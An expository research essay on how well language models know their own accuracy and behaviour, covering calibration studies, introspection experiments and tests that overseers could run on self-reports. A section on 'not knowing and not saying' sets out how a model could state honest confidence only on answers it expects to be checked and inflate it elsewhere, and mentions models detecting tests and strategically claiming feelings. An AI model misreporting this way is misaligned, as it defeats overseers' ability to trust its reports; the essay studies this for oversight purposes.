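The model could barely predict which problems it would get right when it had only the question. Its predictions were very good when it had its full reasoning, and more than half of the improvement came from the last quarter of that reasoning. Many solutions probably reached their final answer in that quarter, so the model may have been recognising a good or bad answer more than following the argument.

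The researchers had trained this model's judgment on trivia, and it did well on maths once it had a solution to look at. This could mean that the training transferred, but this experiment also lacked a comparison with the untrained model, so the training may have contributed nothing.

The judge could also have relied on a much simpler cue, the length of the solution. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that, on 500 problems from the same collection of competition maths, output length alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models. This is presumably because models write more when they have difficulty with a problem. A judge that used only the length of each solution could therefore have scored about 0.91.

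Other apparent signs of self-doubt may also depend on length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in one model's reasoning gave an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, after the researchers removed the effect of length. An outsider can count words too, so this cue requires no privileged access. Length may not work as well on other kinds of question, since its AUROC on multiple-choice questions ranged from 0.52 to 0.80.

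Kale compared two more capable models' confidence before and after answering, using trivia, maths and logic puzzles. Kale instructed the models not to solve the problem before giving their first estimate. This matters because Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models often solve the problem first.

| Questions and model | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, GPT-5.4 | 0.195, 0.194 | 0.567, 0.606 |
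| Trivia, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.071, 0.077 | 0.656, 0.703 |
| Maths, GPT-5.4 | 0.381, 0.315 | 0.719, 0.751 |
| Maths, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.188, 0.108 | 0.500, 0.791 |
| Logic, GPT-5.4 | 0.483, 0.286 | 0.679, 0.690 |
| Logic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.341, 0.472 | 0.767, 0.695 |

Answering the questions changed the models' calibration very little on trivia, where there is little work to learn from. On maths it helped both models, and Claude went from guessing to telling its right answers from its wrong ones well. On logic it improved GPT-5.4's calibration but made Claude's much worse. Claude's average squared error also rose, from 0.316 to 0.456, so it would have done better to repeat its first estimate. Kale attributes this to false certainty that the reasoning created.

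These results are harder to interpret because the models could write at most 450 tokens, or roughly 340 words, per reply. A logic puzzle can easily need more, so some of Claude's solutions may have stopped before they reached an answer. The experiment shows that a model can judge its work badly after a short attempt, but it doesn't show what the same model would do with enough room to finish.

Reasoning can also raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) followed a model through maths problems that included images and measured, at each point in its reasoning, how likely it was to give its eventual answer. That probability grew at about the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong, so growing confidence may show only that the model is settling on an answer. Liu and colleagues describe related failures in debates, where models became more certain as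 they argued and opposing sides could both claim a high chance of being right.

Models also seem to make poor use of their initial confidence estimates. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) asked nine models for their confidence before and after solving 100 problems. Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy at both points. But none of the models consistently reasoned for longer when its confidence was low, and several reasoned for longer when their confidence was high. In Thompson's experiments, by contrast, people spent more time reconsidering answers that felt less right.

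A model may use different processes to judge whether it can solve a problem and to solve it. In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) found that a simple probe could detect how solvable a model judged a maths, code, planning or logic problem to be before it started work. They think the model's internal activity is organised differently when it assesses a problem than when it solves one, which could explain why its confidence doesn't always match its performance.

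### Training the two judgments separately

If the two judgments use different information, it makes sense to train them on different targets, as Finlay and colleagues do in CALIBER. Suppose a model solves a problem in six out of ten attempts. Its confidence before reasoning should be 60% in all ten, because there is no way to tell yet which attempts will succeed. Its confidence afterwards should be as close as possible to 100% in the six successful attempts and to 0% in the other four.

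The method uses squared error for both. With c for confidence before reasoning, s for the model's success rate on the problem, q for confidence afterwards and y for the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the reward for an attempt is

y + [1 − (c − s)²] + [1 − (q − y)²],

plus a point for replying in the right format. The first term gives the model a reason to solve the problem, as in Damani's method.

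Confidence stated before an attempt is hard to train, partly because its target is the same for every attempt at a given problem. Reinforcement learning compares attempts with one another, so if they all state about the same confidence, this part of the reward barely distinguishes between them. In early trials, the model soon settled on a few confidence values and never recovered. The researchers solved this by first training only the confidence judgment made before the attempt, until its estimates covered a wide range.

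To check whether the choice of targets mattered, they also trained a version with the two targets swapped. All the training was on maths. The table shows the ECE of the confidence that models stated after answering.

| Test questions | 7B model, matched and swapped | 30B model, matched and swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Maths similar to the training problems | 0.028, 0.024 | 0.022, 0.087 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.093, 0.123 | 0.025, 0.143 |
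| TriviaQA | 0.082, 0.128 | 0.111, 0.256 |
| SimpleQA | 0.296, 0.529 | 0.399, 0.536 |

The matched targets gave better calibration on all the new kinds of question. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the earlier judgment comes to reflect the type and difficulty of a question, so the later one can reflect the particular answer. For the larger model, the training schedule may account for some of the difference, because the matched version spent 100 of 500 training steps on the first stage, while the swapped version seems to have spent 400.

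Discrimination improved less reliably. On GPQA, the closest of these sets to the hard reasoning that overseers worry about, CALIBER cut the smaller model's ECE from 0.419 to 0.093 but barely changed its AUROC, which went from 0.584 to 0.585. The larger model's AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.731, but a simpler method that trained only the later judgment, with the success rate as its target, did just as well at 0.733.

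## Can a model's self-reports be trusted where nobody can check the answer?

Researchers could measure the calibration and discrimination in all these experiments because they knew the right answers. An overseer who wants to rely on a model's confidence about an unsettled medical question, or a proof that no specialist has time to read, needs some argument for extending those results. The natural one goes like this:

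1. Where people have checked the model's reports, the reports were accurate.
2. The process that produced those reports also produces the ones that nobody can check.
3. So the unchecked reports are accurate too.

The first premise can be measured and is sometimes true, but little follows from it alone. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence. People can check 800 of them, and 720 of those are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated on the checked answers. Its overall accuracy could still be anywhere from 72%, if the other 200 answers are all wrong, to 92%, if they are all right, and the checks alone can't narrow that range.

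### Is it the same process?

A model's reports all come from one network, but the network can produce them in different ways. In experiments by Yax and colleagues, for example, trained confidence followed accuracy less closely in ophthalmology than in arithmetic, so an overseer who had checked only the arithmetic could have overestimated how reliable the model's confidence was in ophthalmology.

Even if a model uses the same process on checked and unchecked questions, it doesn't follow that its self-reports are as accurate on the unchecked ones. A bathroom scale uses the same spring on tiles and on thick carpet, but it may be accurate only on the tiles. The students Koriat tested probably judged ordinary and deceptive questions by the same cues, which worked well for the ordinary questions and badly for the deceptive ones. The argument must therefore also assume that nothing the process depends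 on changes between the checked questions and the unchecked ones.

Philosophers face a similar difficulty with introspection, which is how people judge their own mental states from the inside. Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, examines under what conditions introspection is accurate, and about what, which Alvin Goldman called the problem of calibration. People usually know when they have a headache, but someone who reflects too hastily may think they are exhausted and low when they are really hungry.

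Spener's solution is to look at what people can do with their judgments. If someone with normal sight regularly finds the way home, part of the explanation is that they see the streets correctly. Spener argues that it is likewise rational to accept introspective judgments when doing so helps explain an ability that relies on them. A similar test might work for a model. If it used its confidence to decide which steps of a proof to redo, and this reliably led to sound proofs more often, its confidence in the steps would probably be informative even if nobody had checked those steps. But someone would still have to check the finished proofs.

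### Which past cases count?

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in a forty-step argument in a new branch of mathematics, and the overseer has these (invented) records of earlier answers given with the same confidence:

| Earlier answers | Number checked | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 10,000 | 89% |
| Mathematics | 1,000 | 82% |
| Mathematical arguments of 30 steps or more | 20 | 55% |
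| Long arguments in this branch | 0 | Unknown |

The new argument belongs to all four groups, and the record gives a different estimate for each group it covers. Choosing which group to use is known as the reference class problem. A narrower group seems more relevant but contains fewer cases, and with only 20 cases, chance alone will typically put the share right off by about 11 points. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem arise for other interpretations of probability as well as for the view that probabilities are frequencies, so an overseer can't avoid it by calling the 90% a degree of belief.

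*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem when someone makes many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for an individual case. With enough checked answers, for example, an overseer could adjust a model's confidence until it was calibrated on mathematics, on long arguments and on the two together. But this requires checked answers from each group, and there are none for questions that nobody can check.

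A model is also less likely to have seen the answers to questions nobody can check. A footballer's birthplace is easy to check because many people have written it down, so the model has probably seen it in training. So on questions people can check, an answer tends to be right when the subject is familiar and the answer comes readily. Where nobody has written the answer down, the subject may be just as familiar and an answer may come just as readily, but there is less reason to expect it to be right. Many questions also remain unsettled because they are hard, and people and models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions.

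The case for trusting a model's self-reports is stronger when lack of time is the only obstacle to checking the answers. If a specialist could check any of 10,000 arguments but has time for only 50, a random 50 can represent the rest. This kind of sampling is impossible when nobody could check any of the arguments.

### Training on questions about the model itself

Perhaps the hardest questions to check are whether an AI system feels pain, has desires or is conscious. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, say that what current models state about such things is not good evidence, because it often reflects human writing or the answers that human raters reward. They propose to make it better evidence in three steps:

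1. Train a model on many kinds of question about itself whose answers people can establish, such as how accurate it is on some topic, how it would reply to a given prompt, or whether it looks for wheels when deciding if a picture shows a car.
2. Keep whole categories of question out of the training, and test the model on them.
3. If it does well, ask it the questions that nobody can check.

Perez and Long hope that a model that has learned to apply ideas such as "uncertainty" and "task performance" to itself will also apply "pain" and "desire" to itself correctly. Their proposal grew out of confidence training, and they cite Lin, Hilton and Evans's work with GPT-3 as its inspiration.

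The held-out categories do test whether the reports stay accurate when the subject changes. But each category needs known answers to serve as a test, so the third step still depends on inferring from checked questions to unchecked ones.

Perez and Long suggest that developers try to keep the model from answering by means other than introspection, for example by removing descriptions of it and similar models from its training text. Developers would also limit how much it can reason before replying, so that it can't judge its competence by writing out many answers and studying them. They would train it to be truthful in general, filter or label text that might bias its answers, and avoid rewarding it for any particular claim about its own consciousness.

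They would also train a control model on the same factual questions, plus questions that resemble the ones about the model but don't require introspection. For instance, where the main model learns to give its own average accuracy on SAT maths questions, the control would learn to give the average accuracy on SAT maths questions. Suppose the main model says it has desires 60% of the time and the control says so 30% of the time. The ratio of 2 measures how much the introspective training changed the answer. It can't show that the answer became more accurate, since training a model to describe its inner workings might just make it more likely to claim inner states of every kind.

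Finally, they would check whether the model gives the same answer to different wordings, whether slightly different versions of it agree, whether it keeps its answer when given contrary evidence, and whether its internal activity matches its reports. These consistency checks are mainly useful for exposing bad reports, because a false report can also be consistent, as Fu and colleagues' results showed.

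Perez and Long themselves say they are not confident that the method would work. One of their objections is that the training could change the states it is meant to reveal. If developers reward a model both for saying that it has a preference and for being truthful, the model could earn both rewards by acquiring the preference.

### Do models know how they will behave?

A model's predictions of its own behavior are a useful test, though knowing how it will act is a different kind of self-knowledge from knowing which questions it can answer. Overseers often can't check what a model says it would do in a future situation, but researchers can put it in similar situations and see what it does.

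Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how well models predict their own behaviour, using nine sets of tests. They tested six smaller models and three leading ones, and ran each leading model with and without extended reasoning, for 12 entries in all. One set of tests measured how often a model gave up a right answer when a user insisted on a wrong one, in each of many school and university subjects. Others covered discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's booking rules. Each model predicted its own rate of the behaviour in each condition, and the researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and actual rates.

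| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Seeing the test items helped, but asking the model about itself instead of about capable AI agents in general did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better, at 0.35, than the model's own answers did. That comparison is slightly unfair, since averaging removes some of the noise in individual answers. Blandfort and Pawar made a more even comparison by matching each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

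A test like this can reveal privileged access only if models differ from one another. On one set, which measured accuracy on exam questions by subject, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. This fits the shared sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting found, and it leaves a model almost nothing to know about itself that doesn't also apply to other models. On the airline tests, about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, but the models still predicted themselves poorly, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 when they saw the items. That task was harder, though, because they saw only the start of a long interaction.

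Models' self-reports may contain a small private signal. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for how other models behaved, predictions based on the exact items still correlated at 0.12 with a model's own behaviour. They caution that careful reading of the items could explain this. The leading models did not describe themselves detectably more accurately than the smaller ones, although the data can't rule out a modest improvement.

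Training improved models' self-reports, but only narrowly. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict features of its next reply to a single prompt, such as the second word. Its accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its descriptions of how it behaves across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Training models on their rates of behaviour improved predictions of similar rates without much wider benefit. It also changed the behaviour, so a model could partly be describing how it acted before the training.

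Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model's internal activity while it reads a prompt already contains information about the reply it will give, so training only has to connect that information to a report. But the activity in any one situation wouldn't represent the model's behaviour across hundreds of them. If this is right, their negative results give more reason to doubt a model's assurances about its future conduct than its confidence in a particular answer.

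### Reports that improved beyond the training

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth, who is buying a flat. For each character, they assigned random weights to five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute and compared the answers with the weights implied by the models' own choices.

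The correlation was about 0.5 for both models. It was close to zero for versions that hadn't learned the choices, so the models weren't just guessing what people generally want. The researchers then trained the models to report the weights for some characters and tested them on others, as well as on 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never been trained on.

| Model | Taught preferences, before and after | Untaught preferences, before and after |
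|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.46, 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.70 |

The last column shows that practice at reporting some preferences improved the models' reports of others they hadn't been taught. But these untaught preferences weren't random. A model deciding which cereal Jean Valjean would like must rely on general knowledge, and an outsider with the same knowledge might guess the weights. The training may therefore have taught the models to express common sense more accurately on a scale from −100 to 100. Having one model guess another's weights would help to test this.

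Every test question also had the same form as the training questions. Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't establish whether the models were introspecting, and that they tested only choices between options with several attributes. Their result conflicts less with *Strangers to Themselves* than it seems to, because that study also found gains on reports that closely resembled the training.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, ran a similar experiment on models whose internal workings they could examine. They trained Qwen3-32B on the characters' choices and never on reports. Early in training, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Tests of the choices alone would have shown the early and late versions to be similar,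 although only the later one could describe its preferences accurately. Smaller versions of Qwen3 learned the choices about as well but didn't learn to report them.

The researchers then looked for an internal difference between models that report accurately and models that don't. They trained 32 matched pairs, each with one accurate and one inaccurate model, and measured how much every trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. If a model's reports come from the same components that drive its choices, the two patterns should overlap. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

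This comes close to testing the second premise directly, and it doesn't require knowing whether a report is true. It isn't yet reliable for judging a single model, because accurate and inaccurate models have overlapping scores. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, a rough calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.82 for picking out the accurate models. All the accurate models were built on the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the measure may partly reflect how long each version had been trained.

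Atkinson and colleagues could validate their measure only because they knew the true preferences, which were five numbers per character. They leave open whether it would work for complex reports that nobody can verify. An overseer who used it for those reports would again be inferring from checked cases to unchecked ones, this time about whether the measure works.

### What privileged access would and wouldn't provide

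Other evidence suggests that models have some private information about their own replies. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict their own replies without reasoning first. For example, a model might have to predict the fifth word of a reply, or which side it would take in a moral dilemma after thinking it over. A model generally predicted its own outputs better than other models did. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

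But many apparent demonstrations of introspection have simpler explanations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which a model had to predict a label that researchers had calculated from its internal activity. In one, Llama-3-70B chose the right label out of three 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only two names from the question, and none of the model's later processing, was right 50% of the time. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires more than privileged access, because a model can react to an internal state without representing it. A simple alarm, for example, could report that a model's activity was unusually strong without monitoring it in any richer sense.

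An overseer may only need a model's self-report to be accurate, whether or not it counts as introspection. But a model with privileged access to its own replies could predict perfectly that it will answer "Zurich" and still have no information about whether Zurich is correct. Private signals could help if they correlated with correctness. Ashuach and colleagues found a small signal that did so on factual questions, but people would have to establish that correlation on questions they could check.

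### Not knowing and not saying

A report can be wrong because the model lacks the information, or because its training has given it a reason to report something else. Better self-knowledge fixes only the first problem, because a model with a good estimate of its chance of being right may still state a different figure.

The squared-error reward encourages a model to state its best estimate, but only if someone checks the answer. Suppose the training also gives a small bonus for sounding sure, perhaps because users prefer confident replies. The bonus is b times the stated confidence q, and people check the answer with probability c. If the answer has probability p of being right, the part of the average reward that depends on q is

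bq − c(q − p)².

This is highest when q = p + b/(2c), or when q = 1 if that formula gives a value above 1. If p is 0.6 and b is 0.05, the model does best by stating 62.5% when people check every answer, 85% when they check one in ten, and 100% when they check one in twenty. Its estimate of its own chance is the same in all three cases.

If the model can tell which questions people will check, it does best by stating 62.5% on those and 100% on the rest. Its record would look good, but people couldn't use it to judge the unchecked reports. This case is hypothetical, and none of the experiments described here shows a model doing it. But models recognising tests is a practical concern. Blandfort and Pawar found that some leading models almost never misbehaved in certain tests, and acknowledge that the models may have detected the tests.

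A model can misreport without doing so strategically. Claude Opus 5 may have confidently given answers it was unsure of just because its training rewarded definite answers.

Perez and Long also worry that models might misreport strategically. A model trained to maximise some reward might say it will feel sad unless a user helps it, whether or not it feels anything. Such claims can strongly affect people, and nobody can refute them. Questions whose answers people can't check may therefore give a model more opportunity to misreport, as well as being harder to answer.

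*Strangers to Themselves* gives some evidence about which fault is responsible. In the six sets of tests where a high rate of the behaviour was harmful, models that saw only a description predicted a rate 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact items in one set, about misusing dangerous tools under pressure, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of only 0.06 with their own behaviour, but their predictions about agents in general had a correlation of 0.43 with it. The models evidently had useful information that their self-reports didn't reflect, but it was general information about how AI agents behave, not privileged knowledge.

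Blandfort and Pawar also borrowed a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. They gave six models lists of behaviours and asked only how many the model would show, so that it never had to admit to any particular one. Comparing the counts from lists with and without a harmful behaviour gives an estimate of how often the model expects to show that behaviour. Across four sets of tests, these estimates had zero correlation with what the models did. This suggests that the models didn't know how they would behave, more than that they were hiding it. But a model trained to deny bad behaviour might also lower its count, and the researchers accept that they can't fully separate the two explanations.

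## How could one find out before relying on it?

An overseer can't score a model on questions that nobody can check, but can test whether its confidence stays reliable on checkable questions that differ from easy ones in the same ways. To be useful, the test must give different results for a model that tracks its own chance of success and a model that follows a cue. More questions about birthplaces wouldn't distinguish the two, because a model that goes only by familiar names can look well calibrated on them.

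### Changing familiarity and keeping accuracy the same

Familiarity and accuracy usually go together, so researchers have to look for questions where they don't. A famous footballer's first club may be obscure, while every short article about a forgotten footballer may mention his. Researchers can measure how often the model answers each question correctly, then choose four sets of questions, with high-accuracy and low-accuracy sets for both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. The table shows what two imaginary models would report.

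| Subject | Model's success rate | Confidence if it goes by the name | Confidence if it tracks its chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Famous | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Obscure | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Obscure | 20% | 10% | 20% |

If fame makes no difference to confidence when the success rate is the same, that is evidence of the model's self-knowledge. If confidence changes with fame but not with the success rate, the model is basing its confidence on the name. Passing this test rules out only fame as a cue, and the model could still be relying on another, such as question length.

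One attempt per question is not enough to measure a success rate. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each question, which leaves a typical error of 5 percentage points or less in the measured rate. Researchers also have to repeat the test for every model, because results can differ between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested models' knowledge of 600 subjects of varying popularity. The share of GPT-5.4's stated facts that were correct fell from 69% for the least popular group to 62% for the most popular, while DeepSeek V3.2's share rose from 37% to 48%.

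Familiarity is hard to measure too. Brzezinka found that a model's internal familiarity score helped predict its errors even after accounting for subject area and Wikipedia page views, so equally popular names may not be equally familiar to a model. Asking the model whether it recognises a name isn't reliable either. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of the invented names used as controls.

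*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) shows why the four sets are necessary. On multiple-choice questions, models' average confidence stayed between 54% and 59% however popular their chosen option was, while their accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. Because accuracy varied with popularity, the result can't show whether popularity kept confidence from falling with accuracy or whether the models gave similar figures every time.

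A test that takes less work is to delete everything from a question except its names and nouns. If a predictor of the model's success does as well with only these words as with the whole question, it can't depend on what is being asked. Ashuach and colleagues found that these words accounted for much of their probes' success on factual questions and competition maths, but not on grade-school word problems.

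### Holding out whole kinds of question

Developers often test a model on a random sample of questions kept out of training, but these questions share all the cues of the training set. Researchers would learn more by holding out whole subjects, levels of difficulty and forms of reasoning, first separately and then together. After training a model on easy lookups about sport, for example, they could test it on easy lookups about chemistry, hard lookups about sport and easy reasoning about sport, and then on hard reasoning about chemistry. This would help them identify which change caused a failure.

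*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) uses a series of tests like this on a system that predicts whether an AI agent's code will run. The tests begin with held-out tasks from the training collection, move to a different collection with the same agent, and end with a new domain and new tools.

On the held-out kind of question, the trained model should have a clearly higher AUROC than the untrained model. A lower ECE alone is much weaker evidence. The held-out questions also become less useful as a test with repeated use, because a team that tries twenty training methods and keeps the one that does best on them has in effect trained on them.

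### Comparing a model with an outsider

Researchers can test whether a model's confidence reflects more than a sense of difficulty that other models share. They train model A and model B on the same record of A's results, then have both predict A's results on new questions. They repeat this with B's results, in case one model is the better predictor overall. If each model predicts its own results better than the other does, each probably has some private information about itself. If they do equally well, the confidence may still be useful, but the overseer could get it from another model, and it will probably miss weaknesses unique to the model being tested.

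The comparison is most sensitive on questions where one model succeeds and the other fails, but the training should cover all questions, as Ashuach and colleagues' did. If they had trained only on questions where the models differed, a probe could have predicted whether the other model would succeed and then given the opposite answer.

Most results of this kind are evidence against private information. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour, and neither predicted itself better than the other model did. Blandfort and Pawar showed models records of their own past behaviour, and the models' predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did. An outside model that read the same records reached 0.28. Training might hide private information, so *Generalized Correctness Models* also had five models judge one another's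 answers without any training, and again found that models had no consistent advantage in judging their own.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's explanation of its answer helped outsiders predict its behaviour more than another model's explanation of the same answer did. This was true even for models that don't write out their reasoning first, so access to that reasoning can't be the whole cause. But the study concerned behaviour, not correctness, and an explanation may reveal a model's habits without any introspection.

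### Changing the wording or the model

Confidence shouldn't change when only the wording of the instructions does. A model that fails this test is unreliable. For example, a few irrelevant words disrupted the judgments of Fu and colleagues' model. But passing the test proves little. *Calibration Is Not Enough* tried ten wordings and compared the cases where the model's answer kept the same meaning. The model's stated confidence typically varied by only 1 or 2 points, yet its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.61 on one set of factual questions.

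A more revealing test is to change the answer and see whether the model's stated confidence changes. When models gave answers with different meanings to the same question, their stated confidence hardly changed. If two answers can't both be right and a model gives each of them 80%, at least one of those figures is too high. An overseer can therefore catch some bad confidence reports even on questions whose answers nobody can check.

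Overseers should also repeat their tests after each update, because a judge of what a model knows can go out of date, as Fu and colleagues found. The most useful questions to repeat are those on which the model's success rate has changed, since confidence based only on the question would stay the same, as in the comparison of saved versions by Wang, Hofweber and colleagues.

### Comparing models of unequal accuracy

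Suppose two models state 90% confidence in every answer. One is right 80% of the time and has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, while the other is right 60% of the time and has an ECE of 0.30. The more accurate model looks much better calibrated, although neither model's stated confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Similarly, a model that gets better at maths can look as if its self-knowledge has improved.

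Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, tested how much this matters. They compared small models with large ones, and models that reasoned at length with the same models when they didn't, using three ways to make the comparison fairer:

- They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- They gave more weight to the more accurate model's errors, until right and wrong answers counted in the same proportions for both models.
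- They had both models rate the same pool of answers.

These corrections often changed which model seemed better calibrated, in up to 53% of the comparisons by size and up to 65% of those by reasoning, depending on the method and the measure of confidence. So some of the apparent gain in self-knowledge from size or reasoning comes from better answers.

Reweighting, however, can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. In the example above, each right answer from the more accurate model would count 0.75 times and each wrong one twice. Both models would then have an ECE of 0.30, as they should. But the same weights would give an ECE of 0.20 to a perfectly calibrated model that always states 80% and is right 80% of the time. Keeping only shared successes and failures can distort calibration in a similar way. It would be safer to choose, in advance, questions on which the two models have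 the same measured success rate. AUROC avoids this problem because the weights don't affect how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

An overseer who has already chosen a model needs to know its calibration on the work it will do, without reweighting. Equal accuracy matters for claims that a new model or training method has better self-knowledge.

### Averages that hide bad regions

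A model might state 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, half about history and half about chemistry. If it is right 95% of the time on history and 65% on chemistry, it is right 80% of the time overall and its expected calibration error is zero. Yet its confidence is 15 points too low on history and 15 points too high on chemistry. A tester who scores the two subjects separately will notice this, but the division that matters may not match any obvious label.

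Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a way to find regions of questions where a model is miscalibrated, without defining those regions first. They score each answer 1 or 0 and subtract the model's confidence. A single difference is weak evidence of miscalibration, because even a well-calibrated model is sometimes wrong. They therefore train a small network to place questions with similar calibration errors near one another, and average the differences among neighbours. They then check on new questions whether the model is miscalibrated in the regions they found.

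They applied this to all 48 combinations of 12 base models and four sets of questions. In 18 of these, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. Those regions held 41% of the test questions on average. Standard methods of rescaling confidence reduced the overall error but often made calibration worse where it had been good.

The method still needs marked answers from every region. It can show that a model is overconfident on some of the chemistry questions people have marked, but it can't find a similar problem among questions nobody has marked.

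### How many clean cases are enough?

Some errors are too harmful to accept even 1% of the time. Suppose an overseer checks n randomly chosen answers that the model gave with very high confidence and finds no errors. If the true error rate is e and the errors are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 answers, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Finding no errors in 300 answers therefore supports an error rate under 1% with 95% confidence.

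If n test cases contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate e is about 3/n. This comes from setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Supporting a claim of "under 0.1%" therefore takes about 3,000 cases with no errors. A single error among 300 cases raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

Long arguments need even more evidence because every step has to be sound. The overseer would need to see about 1,140 steps without an error to support 90% confidence in a forty-step argument.

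The limit holds only for questions from the same population as the checked ones. If 30 of the 300 clean cases were hard, the limit for hard questions is about 10%, not 1%. Choosing a model for its clean record can also make the limit unreliable. If twenty models all have a true error rate of 1%, about one of them will get through 300 cases without an error. An overseer who chooses a model this way should test it again on new cases.

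### Hard questions with checkable answers

People or computers can check the answers to some hard questions. For example, a proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, however long the proof is. A researcher could ask a model how sure it is of an argument written in ordinary prose, then have the argument translated into a formal language and checked.

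The formal proof check is strict, but Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that it shows only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. A failed translation into formal language also doesn't prove that the original argument was wrong. If only the clearest arguments are translated successfully, a test based on them will make the model's confidence look better than it is.

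Mathematicians can also referee ordinary proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' research whose proofs were unpublished, so the systems can't have memorised them. Refereeing is slow and uncertain, though. After the first batch of ten problems, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that at least five of its model's proofs were likely correct. OpenAI had initially believed another proof was likely correct too, but later judged it incorrect.

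In the third batch, a system could decline a problem and score zero, while a submitted proof scored between −1 and 1. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, while Siege, an add-on for Claude Opus 5.5, declined five and solved three of the five it submitted. Declining those five may reflect good judgment about what it could solve, but nobody can tell without seeing what it would have written for them. Ten problems is also a very small sample, and even ten confident proofs without an error would show only that the error rate was below about 26%.

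Programming tasks are easier to test in large numbers. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models from late 2025 the same 100 tasks, from a collection in which the average solution changes 107 lines of code. Another copy of each model, which could not run the code, estimated the chance of success before the work began, after reading the finished code, and again after being told to look for bugs.

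| Model | Tasks solved | Average confidence after reading the code | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reading the code | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and seeing the finished code didn't help them tell success from failure. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC are uncertain. Agreement between the models didn't make their predictions reliable. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and they were right on only 13% of those.

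Looking for bugs cut GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30. But its confidence fell by about as much on successful tasks (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points), so it had become more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. Rescaling its original confidence figures gave an ECE of 0.01. Claude's confidence fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, which suggests that it did get better at telling them apart, though the difference could be due to chance. Newer models may do better, and the same comparison would show whether they had learned anything about individual tasks.

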